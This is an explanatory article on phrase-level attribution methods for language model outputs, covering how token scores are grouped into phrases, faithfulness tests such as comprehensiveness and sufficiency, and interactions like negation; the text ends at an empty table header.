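# Phrase-level explanations of language model outputs: how token attributions are grouped, and how faithful the groups are

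## What is a phrase-level explanation?

A phrase-level explanation of a language model's output assigns importance to whole phrases of a text, such as "two women". It is a type of attribution, which scores each piece of a text by how much it influenced the output. The pieces are usually tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Token scores can be hard to interpret because many tokens mean little by themselves. Researchers in natural language processing have therefore tried to group tokens into phrases, and have had to ask whether the phrases still reflect what the model did.

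Attribution is one of several ways to explain a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses explanations that highlight parts of the input alongside free-text rationales, which justify an output in ordinary sentences, and chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. Highlights carry less information than sentences do, but a researcher can check them more directly by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the output changes. A researcher cannot test a free-text rationale this way because it is not part of the input.

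### From tokens to an output

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. The cuts need not respect words: Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can break into "_sp" and "ending". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. At the end it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A generative model picks a token on the basis of these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the generated tokens, the probability of the whole output is

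$$P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

A classifier is built in much the same way but chooses from a few labels, so it has only one output to explain. Most of the direct evidence about phrase-level explanations comes from small classifiers from 2023 and 2024, which were versions of BERT and BART that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for one task. A common task is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) uses the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", with the label "contradiction". For simplicity, this section treats each word as one token, so the model reads eight tokens.

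### What an attribution score claims

An attribution method might give "women" a score of 0.3 and "are" a score of 0.01. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes heat-maps of such scores as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. Each claim is about one model, one input and one output. Wrong outputs can be explained this way too, so the scores don't show whether the output is right.

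For generative models, the claim must be more specific because each generated token is an output that then becomes an input to the next step. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things: which number to explain (a logit, a probability or its logarithm), what to hold fixed, which output to explain, what process generated it, and which pieces of text may receive a score. Different choices can produce different scores, each correct for the question it answers. For example, suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt may receive credit, it goes to "black".

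These choices have measurable effects. Nguyen ran integrated gradients, a method described below, on the generative model OLMoE-1B-7B with 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question. When Nguyen prevented those tokens from receiving any attribution, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared an average of 56% of their top five tokens. The ranking also changed when Nguyen explained the logarithm of a token's probability instead of its logit, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings. Users of classifiers also have to choose between explaining the logit and the log probability.

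### Four sources of scores

$D$ is the set of all input tokens, and $S$ is any subset of it. The function $f(S)$ gives the number being explained, such as the probability of "contradiction", when the model receives only the tokens in $S$ and a neutral placeholder replaces the others.

The most direct source is removal, or ablation. The analyst takes out one token $i$ and records how far the number falls:

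$$\phi_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing one token at a time takes little compute, but it can miss tokens that substitute for each other. For example, a model might give "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 when both "men" and "walking" are present, 0.90 when only one of them is, and 0.10 when neither is. Each word then scores only 0.05, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.85.

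Shapley values deal with this case by averaging over contexts. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them a general method, SHAP, for scoring the features behind a single prediction. A token's score is its average effect when it joins every possible subset of the other tokens:

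$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

When only "men" and "walking" are considered, each receives half of (0.90 − 0.10) plus half of (0.95 − 0.90), which is 0.425, and the two scores add up to the full change of 0.85. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the tokens. Eight tokens have 256 subsets and each further token doubles the count, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

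Integrated gradients need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input number changes slightly. The method moves the embeddings in small steps from an empty baseline to their real values, adds up the gradients along the way, and assigns each token its share. In theory, the shares sum exactly to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output on the real text. Nguyen found that the sums were far off on OLMoE, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks and can switch between them along the path. At 50 steps, the median discrepancy was 121% of the change to be explained. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in ranked order beat a random order for 91% of the outputs tested.

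Attention weights take almost no extra work to obtain, because the model already computes them. In each layer, it updates every token's representation with a weighted mixture of the others, and the weights form a table with a number for each pair of tokens. Each layer has several such tables, one per attention head, so the analyst has to choose which to use. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the top-layer head that contributed most to the predicted label. Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights explain anything, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting them merely because they look interpretable. A weight describes how one layer mixes information, not how much the output would change without the token.

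### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three forms of explanation for a two-part input. A span here is any unbroken run of tokens, and a phrase is a span that has meaning on its own. The scores in this table are invented.

| Form | Highest-scoring pieces in the example |
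|---|---|
| Single tokens | "men" 0.30; "women" 0.28; "walking" 0.17; "running" 0.15 |
| Token pairs | "women" + "men" 0.41; "running" + "walking" 0.24; "Two" + "Two" 0.03 |
| Span pairs | "Two women" + "Two men"; "are running" + "are walking" |

Single-token scores don't show how tokens relate to each other. The label depends on the contradiction between "women" and "men", but the list would be the same if the model had processed each word separately, without comparing the sentences.

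Token pairs restore the relation by giving one score to each combination of a premise token and a hypothesis token. All the sources that need more than just removing tokens have a version for pairs. For Shapley values, Sun and colleagues measured each token's effect only in subsets that already contained its partner, then averaged the two results. However, pairs leave out the surrounding phrase. This matters little in the running example, because "women" and "men" make sense alone. But in a fact-checking case from Sun and colleagues, one important token pair is "USA" and "California", and the connection between them is unclear. A span pair from the same case, "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County", makes the connection clear.

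Span pairs, in turn, do not show which tokens influenced the output. "Two" is included with "women" whether or not it had any influence, and the scoring method determines how it affects the span pair's score. Suppose the four token pairs inside "Two women" and "Two men" score 0.41, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Ray Choudhury and colleagues add up the token-pair scores, which gives 0.46 and tends to favour long spans. Sun and colleagues describe an average, here 0.115, which penalises spans for every word that has little influence. A span pair also does not identify how its spans are related, since the same format is used for opposites and synonyms, and it cannot represent reasoning that involves three or more spans at once.

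### Two routes to a phrase

An analyst can choose the phrases before computing any scores. Captum, a software library described by Miglani and colleagues, lets users do this for generative models. Their example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the user defines the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as the units. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" keeps the sentence natural, whereas replacing "Palm" alone would yield a city that does not exist, and the model's output for such a text may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. In their demonstration, the city received a score of 1.08 for the continuation "golfing" and −0.88 for "hiking". The result is a list of single phrases with one score each. The three-way division above does not cover this form, but it is as much a phrase-level explanation as a span pair is.

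Dividing the text into phrases before scoring also reduces computation. Splitting the example into "Two women", "are running", "Two men" and "are walking" leaves 16 subsets to consider instead of 256. However, the boundaries come from the analyst or a grammar parser, and the model may have combined the words differently, which no score computed afterwards will reveal.

The other approach scores the tokens first, then groups them based on the scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat the tokens of both sentences as points in a network, with attention weights as the strength of the links between the sentences. They then use a standard procedure, the Louvain algorithm, to search for communities, which are groups of tokens with unusually strong links to one another. Neighbouring tokens in a community are merged into spans. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) follows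 the same procedure and accepts a pair of spans only if they come from different parts of the input.

Testing every candidate by deletion is impractical for all but very short texts. A four-word sentence contains 10 spans, so two of them have 100 span pairs, while two thirty-word sentences have more than 216,000. Grouping tokens by their scores avoids that search and doesn't require deciding beforehand where phrases begin. But the boundaries are only as good as the token scores, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their spans can start or stop in the middle of a phrase.

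Dividing the text into phrases first makes it possible to measure how much a given phrase mattered. Grouping tokens afterwards instead produces a hypothesis about which tokens belong together, which still needs to be tested on the model.

### Faithful, plausible, intelligible, coherent

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. For attribution scores, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) says this means the top-ranked features must be important to the prediction and the bottom-ranked ones less so. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons people give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing explanations with passages that human annotators highlighted, and that an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful.

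Intelligibility is how readily people can read an explanation and use it correctly. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, stress that it varies with the audience and hold that it is independent of faithfulness. They also make plausibility a precondition of intelligibility, which seems too strong. By their own account, a faithful explanation that strikes people as absurd is evidence of a fault in the model, and people must understand the explanation to use it as evidence. Semantic coherence is the degree to which a group of tokens, rather than the whole explanation, forms a meaningful unit, as "two women" does but "women are" does not.

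An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, a classifier might answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "men" and ignore everything else. The span pair "are running" and "are walking" would then be coherent, easy to read and close to a reason a person might give, but wholly unfaithful, because deleting both spans wouldn't change the model's answer. The single token "men" would be faithful and readable, but less plausible, because a person would also mention "women". The span "men are" contains the decisive word but is a poor phrase. A list of the model's answers to all 256 subsets of the eight tokens would be perfectly accurate but of little use to most readers.

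An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. This warning matters for phrases, which are attractive largely because they read well. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that research on large language models' self-explanations has similarly favoured convincing explanations over accurate ones.

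Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because a summary of a model's computation has to leave something out. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across models, tasks and even individual inputs. On this view, good results on sentence pairs with a fine-tuned BERT justify confidence in a phrase-level method only in that setting, until it is tested in others.

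## How is faithfulness tested when explanations differ in length?

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of an explanation by editing the input and measuring how the model's output changes. If the output depends on the tokens in the explanation, deleting them should change it a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should change it little (sufficiency). Both results also depend on how many tokens the explanation contains, which makes it hard to compare single tokens with phrases.

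### The standard measures

Let $R$ be the set of tokens in the explanation and let $f$ give the probability of the label that the model originally chose. Then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(D) - f(D \setminus R), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(D) - f(R).$$

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) takes these definitions from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, which means that the explanation's tokens alone almost preserve the original probability. Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for a pair of sentences, 0.30 when "women" and "men" are removed, and 0.80 when only those two words remain. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.10, both good results. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident without the supposedly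 important tokens, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) treats as a sign that the attributions may be unfaithful.

Papers differ on whether a high or low sufficiency score is good. Sun and colleagues count how often the predicted label stays the same when only the explanation's tokens are kept, so a high score is good in their paper.

Both measures require a decision about how far down the ranking $R$ should go. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single cut-off by repeating the test at $K$ sizes and averaging the results:

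$$\text{AOPC-Comp} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(D) - f(D \setminus R_k)\bigr], \qquad \text{AOPC-Suff} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(D) - f(R_k)\bigr].$$

Here $R_k$ is the set of top-ranked tokens at the $k$-th size. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency still indicate a more faithful explanation. The sizes vary between papers. *A Multilingual Perspective* uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens (17% on average), while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% (30% on average), so their scores are not comparable. Percentages also work poorly on short inputs, because 10% of an eight-token sentence pair is less than one token.

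Post-hoc accuracy asks only whether the model's answer survives. It is the share of inputs in a dataset $X$ for which the model gives the same label when it receives only the top $k$ pieces of the explanation:

$$\text{PHA}(k) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(R_k(x)) = \hat{y}(x)\bigr].$$

A high score is good. The measure is easy to interpret but coarse, since it counts a fall in the label's probability from 0.90 to 0.51 as no change.

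### One explanation, three verdicts

In an invented example, a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90, and an analyst wants to compare a token-level explanation with a phrase-level one.

| Removed from the input | Tokens removed | New probability | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Top phrase | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Five top tokens | 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

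If the analyst compares the top item of each explanation, the phrase scores better, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.40 rather than 0.20. But this also removes five times as much text, and removing more text usually lowers the probability further, whatever the text is. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises with the fraction of words removed, and that sufficiency naturally falls with the fraction kept. Both trends make a longer explanation look better.

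Dividing each drop by the number of tokens reverses the result, and the single token scores higher, 0.20 to 0.08. This overcorrects when the effect of removal saturates, meaning that each further token adds less than the one before. The token-level explanation's score falls from 0.20 to 0.11 per token when the analyst takes five tokens from the same ranking instead of one. The total drop also cannot exceed 0.90, so even a five-token phrase that accounted for the whole prediction would score at most 0.18 per token, below the single token's 0.20.

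Scores can saturate even when explanations are short. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared normalised versions of both measures at different explanation lengths. On a dataset of medical texts averaging 365 tokens, comprehensiveness changed relatively little as the explanation grew. The paper suggests that deleting 2% of such a text, about six tokens, may already remove everything relevant to the task. Adding more tokens to the explanation would then not raise its score, but the score would still be divided by the larger number of tokens.

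This affects how to read a result from Ray Choudhury and colleagues. They asked people to mark related spans in sentence pairs at two levels, such as "two women" with "two men" and, more narrowly, "women" with "men". The spans had no importance scores, so the researchers couldn't rank them and cut at a fixed size. Instead, they divided the faithfulness scores by the number of perturbed tokens. Spans averaged between 2.5 and 6.5 tokens at the broad level and little more than one at the narrow level, and the longer spans generally scored lower on comprehensiveness. The researchers expected this because longer spans can include extraneous words, but dividing by the number of tokens would produce the same pattern if the scores saturate. Their comparison with random phrases is safer, because they drew the lengths of those phrases from the same distribution as the lengths of the human spans.

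The third option is to give both explanations the same number of tokens. With five tokens each, the token-level explanation in the table scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40. Sun and colleagues do this by counting the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for each input and letting the other explanations use the same number. AOPC keeps the number of tokens equal only if its steps count tokens. If they count items, as in "the top three spans", more text is again removed at every step for the explanation with longer items.

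An equal budget is the best of the three comparisons for finding out which tokens the model depended on. It puts phrases at a disadvantage in the comprehensiveness test, because a phrase such as "the most populous county in the USA" uses part of its budget on "the" and "in", while a list of tokens can use all of it on influential words. This disadvantage is evidence about faithfulness, because "the" and "in" take up space in the explanation whether or not they affected the output. The test does not measure whether the phrase is easier to understand.

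### Matching budgets when scores are probabilities

The same problem appears in a less obvious form in soft perturbation, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* and Zhao and Shan adapted to generative models in 2024. Instead of deleting a fixed set of tokens, the test treats each attribution score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each embedding with probability $s_i$. The version for generative models then compares the model's next-token probabilities $p_v$ on the full text with its probabilities $p'_v$ on the damaged text, using the Hellinger distance:

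$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \bigl(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\bigr)^2}.$$

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance after zeroing every embedding, the two scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0},$$

where NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. High is good for both.

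*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that the expected share of tokens kept equals the average score. A method that gives generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which inflates its results on both tests. For example, if method A scores three tokens 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and method B scores them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the two methods rank the tokens identically, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 0.84 tokens for A and 1.4 for B.

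To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average reaches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ turns A's scores into exactly B's, and the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under the resulting curve.

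The correction changed the ranking of methods considerably. The following table gives sufficiency results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. DeepLIFT, saliency and Input×Gradient trace the output back to the tokens, much as integrated gradients do, and Value Zeroing blanks out token representations inside the model.

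| Method | Words kept on average, uncorrected | Original Soft-NS | Corrected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

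Random scores came second in the original test only because they kept the most words. After the correction, random scores came last, raw attention rose from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second.

Even with equal retention, random scores still narrowly beat integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, saliency and Input×Gradient in the corrected comprehensiveness test on the same reviews. Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either would be a problem for phrase-level explanations, which usually contain far less than half the text. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness, but Huang and Chan had used the same metric to choose its number of layers for each model and dataset,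 which gave it an advantage over methods that ran on default settings.

Huang and Chan tested only token-level methods. The bias would probably affect phrases too, because a phrase-level method can easily raise the average score by giving every token the score of its whole phrase.

### Does the model understand the damaged text?

All these tests use the change in the output to measure what the deleted tokens contributed. But a model trained on ordinary sentences may never have processed "Two are" followed by "Two are walking", or a sentence with zeros in place of some embeddings. Its output could change because the evidence is gone or because the input is strange, and the drop in probability does not show which. Soft perturbation was meant to reduce this problem, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that their perturbed embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

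*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered the perturbed inputs, either because the model saw such inputs or because the training explicitly regularised its behaviour on them. For a standard model, inputs perturbed with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks generally fail the validity condition.

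Their own model, Steerling-8B, is designed to meet it. It is a masked diffusion model. During training, a mask token randomly replaces some tokens and the model learns to reconstruct the original text, so text with masked tokens is a normal input for it. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work had achieved something similar by adding masking to fine-tuning, which is more practical for small classifiers.

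This definition comes from Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, and it suits its product. It is also stricter than most. An explanation that correctly predicted the effect of every deletion on an ordinary classifier would still not count as faithful, because of the classifier's training. It seems more reasonable to treat validity as a condition on the test, because without it a large drop is weak evidence about how the model handles normal text.

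Training a model on masked inputs may also prepare it less well for missing phrases than for missing single tokens. If training masks each token independently, the gaps are mostly scattered. Of the 15,504 ways to mask five tokens out of 20, only 16 mask five tokens in a row.

Equal token budgets do not remove this difficulty. Deleting five separate words can break the grammar of several clauses, while deleting one phrase may leave the rest of the sentence intact. That extra damage could account for part of the token-level explanation's lead in the earlier example (0.55 against 0.40). A useful control compares each explanation with random deletions of the same size and shape, using scattered words for a token list and unbroken spans for a phrase. The random phrases of Ray Choudhury and colleagues provide this control for spans.

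### When the output is text

A classifier always returns a probability for the label being tested, but a generative model can respond to a shortened prompt with entirely different sentences. The analyst therefore needs to measure how much of the original output remains. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this, with whole sentences as the units of explanation.

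The ESCI method explains models that users can access only through prompts and responses. It first trains a small surrogate, an energy-based model, to assign a lower number, called energy, to matching prompts and responses than to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that they have low energy with a chosen output sentence and the unselected ones have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short.

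To test a selection $x_S$ from prompt $x$, Rezaee and colleagues run the original language model again and measure how well its output preserves the target sentence $y_T$:

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \mathcal{C} = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{Gap} = \mathcal{S} - \mathcal{C}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ measures preservation instead of loss, so the standard directions are reversed. High sufficiency $\mathcal{S}$ and low comprehensiveness $\mathcal{C}$ are good, and so is a high gap.

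The first version of $\mathcal{F}$ uses entailment. A separate classifier judges whether the new text entails or contradicts the target sentence, and the score is the probability of entailment when those are the only two options. The second version uses embedding similarity: it converts every sentence into a vector and takes the highest cosine similarity between the target and any sentence of the new text. The third does not generate new text at all. It makes the model read the target sentence after a modified prompt $x'$ and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, giving $\mathcal{L}(x', y_T)$. It then rescales the total between an empty prompt and the full prompt, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1:

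$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{logprob}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x', y_T) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset, y_T)}{\mathcal{L}(x, y_T) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset, y_T)}.$$

Rezaee and colleagues tested these measures on WikiBio, where the model writes a short biography from a list of facts. The table shows the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. String matching selects the facts whose wording resembles the target sentence. LIME, a widely used attribution method adapted here to sentences, fits a simple model to the effects of many deletions. For the self-explanation, Llama itself rated each sentence's importance.

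| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's self-explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Random selection comes last on every measure, but the ranking of the other methods depends on $\mathcal{F}$. String matching has by far the largest gap on log probability but a smaller gap than ESCI on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment, which does not depend on exact wording. They also argue that testing with log probabilities is circular for methods that compute their scores from log probabilities.

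The entailment scores are also open to doubt. String matching should do well on this task because the model is supposed to build each sentence from the listed facts, and Rezaee and colleagues call string matching a "quasi-ground truth". The entailment score also has no neutral option. If the new biography leaves out a birthplace, it neither entails nor contradicts the original sentence about that birthplace, but the classifier must still divide the probability between entailment and contradiction.

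Generation adds a further difficulty, because the model can produce the content of the removed sentences from what it learned in training. For example, if a well-known scientist's birthplace is removed from a biography in the prompt, the model may still generate it. After ESCI's selections were removed, Llama's entailment score was still 0.512. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the limited effect of removal across all methods to this kind of memory. Weak comprehensiveness is therefore not good evidence that the explanation was wrong, since the model may have used the deleted sentence originally and relied on memory only once it was gone. Subtracting the score for an empty prompt removes what the model could predict without any context, but an empty prompt may not trigger the same memory, because it doesn't name the scientist.

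The length problem also affects the tests on generated text. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score instead of a fixed number, and nothing in the gap penalises a long selection. Under the log-probability formula, an explanation that selects the entire prompt has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0, so it gets a perfect gap of 1 without identifying anything. Comparing methods at the same number of selected sentences, or the same number of tokens where sentences vary in length, would remove the advantage of selecting more text.

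## Is a phrase's effect the sum of its words' effects?

A phrase's effect is usually not the sum of its words' effects, because one word can change the effect of another. Negation is the standard example. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the text "not good", and an analyst records the probability it assigns to a positive label when different words are present. The numbers are invented.

| Words present | Probability of a positive verdict |
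|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.45 |
| "good" | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Removing "not" from the full text raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, so "not" has an effect of −0.80. Removing "good" raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an effect of −0.35. These add up to −1.15, which is impossible for a probability. The joint effect, found by removing both words at once, is only 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. The difference of −0.75 is the interaction between the two words:

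$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\emptyset) = 0.10 - 0.45 - 0.90 + 0.50 = -0.75.$$

Adding words to an empty text, instead of removing them from the full one, shows where the discrepancy comes from. On its own, "not" has an effect of −0.05 and "good" has an effect of +0.40, for a sum of 0.35. Together they have an effect of −0.40, so the interaction between them is −0.75. Adding the words one at a time to an empty text misses this interaction, while removing them one at a time from the full text counts it twice, because removing either word also removes the interaction.

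Words that are related in different ways can have the same interaction. In the earlier example of "men" and "walking", where either word was almost enough for the label "contradiction", the interaction is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10, which is also −0.75. Those words substitute for each other, whereas in the current example one word reverses the other.

### What additive scores hide

Shapley values average the two views. "Not" receives the average of −0.05 and −0.80, which is −0.425, and "good" receives the average of 0.40 and −0.35, which is 0.025. These add up to the joint effect of −0.40 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and on an empty text, and here the phrase is the full text.

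The two scores have the correct sum, but each includes half of the interaction, which is no longer visible separately. "Good" looks irrelevant, although it has a large effect both with and without "not". A second classifier could produce exactly the same Shapley values with no interaction. It would give a probability of 0.50 with neither word, 0.075 with "not", 0.525 with "good" and 0.10 with both. This classifier treats "good" as nearly neutral, and no calculation on the two scores can distinguish it from the first.

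Integrated gradients divide interactions among inputs in a similar way. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) writes the model's output as a sum of products of its inputs and works out how much of each product is credited to each input. Integrated gradients split a term such as $x_1x_2$ equally, but give two thirds of $x_1^2x_2$ to $x_1$. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) recovers the interactions between pairs by applying integrated gradients a second time, to the scores from the first. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network trained from scratch classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence.

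In a longer text, even the sum of the Shapley values can differ from the phrase's own effect. Suppose the text is "not good yet", and "yet" changes the probability only when both other words are present, raising it by 0.20. The full text then has a probability of 0.30. The effect of "not good" is −0.40 on its own and −0.20 when measured by removing it from the full text. Its two Shapley values add up to about −0.27, because the method gives each of the three words a third of the 0.20. If the analyst treats "not good" as a single unit from the start, its Shapley value is −0.30.

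### Sum, mean and maximum

Combining token scores is still attractive because it needs no further runs of the model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the sum, Sun and colleagues use the mean, and the maximum is another simple choice. All three depend on the span's length, even when the scores contain no information. The table assumes that token scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

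| | One word | Five words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Expected maximum | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Expected mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a mean above 0.8 | 20% | 0.8% |

Summing token scores favours long spans, and if no score is negative, the whole text always ranks first. The maximum favours long spans less, because an extra token raises it only if that token outscores all the others. But every span that contains the highest-scoring token gets the same score, so the maximum cannot show where a phrase should end. The mean has no length bias on average, but short spans still rank highest because high and low scores cancel in longer ones, and no span can have a higher mean than its best single token.

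The Shapley values for the two words in "not good" sum to −0.40 and average −0.20, and the value with the largest magnitude is −0.425. Only the sum equals the phrase's joint effect, and the sum for the same two words would not equal it if the input were "not good yet".

### Scoring the phrase itself

Instead of adding up the words' effects, an analyst can run the model with and without the whole phrase, but must then choose what words surround it. In "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so ordinary removal gives the word a negative score. To measure what combining two phrases adds, the analyst needs a score for each phrase that excludes the other's effect.

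Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed averaging over many contexts. Their method, sampling and occlusion, works as follows for a phrase $p$:

1. Take out the $N$ words closest to the phrase.
2. Fill the gap with words drawn from a language model trained on the same kind of text, and repeat this $K$ times. Jin and colleagues used $N=10$ and $K=20$.
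3. For each new context $c_k$, run the classifier with the phrase and again with padding in its place.
4. Average the differences:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(c_k, p) - s(c_k, \text{padding})\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the classifier's raw score for a label. To score "good" in "not good", the method replaces "not" with other likely words, so "good" should come out positive. The phrase "not good" should come out negative, and the gap between its score and the sum of its words' scores measures what the combination adds. Repeating this for every phrase in a grammatical tree of the sentence produces a hierarchical explanation, with scores for words, phrases and clauses.

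Averaging makes the score less faithful, because it measures the phrase's usual effect in the model rather than its effect in this sentence. Jin and colleagues accept that their method is closer to a general explanation of the model than to an explanation of a single output.

They tested it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. The table's phrase correlations compare each method's scores with those ratings. The word correlations compare the scores with the weights of a linear model that has one weight per word. LSTMs are an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

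| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
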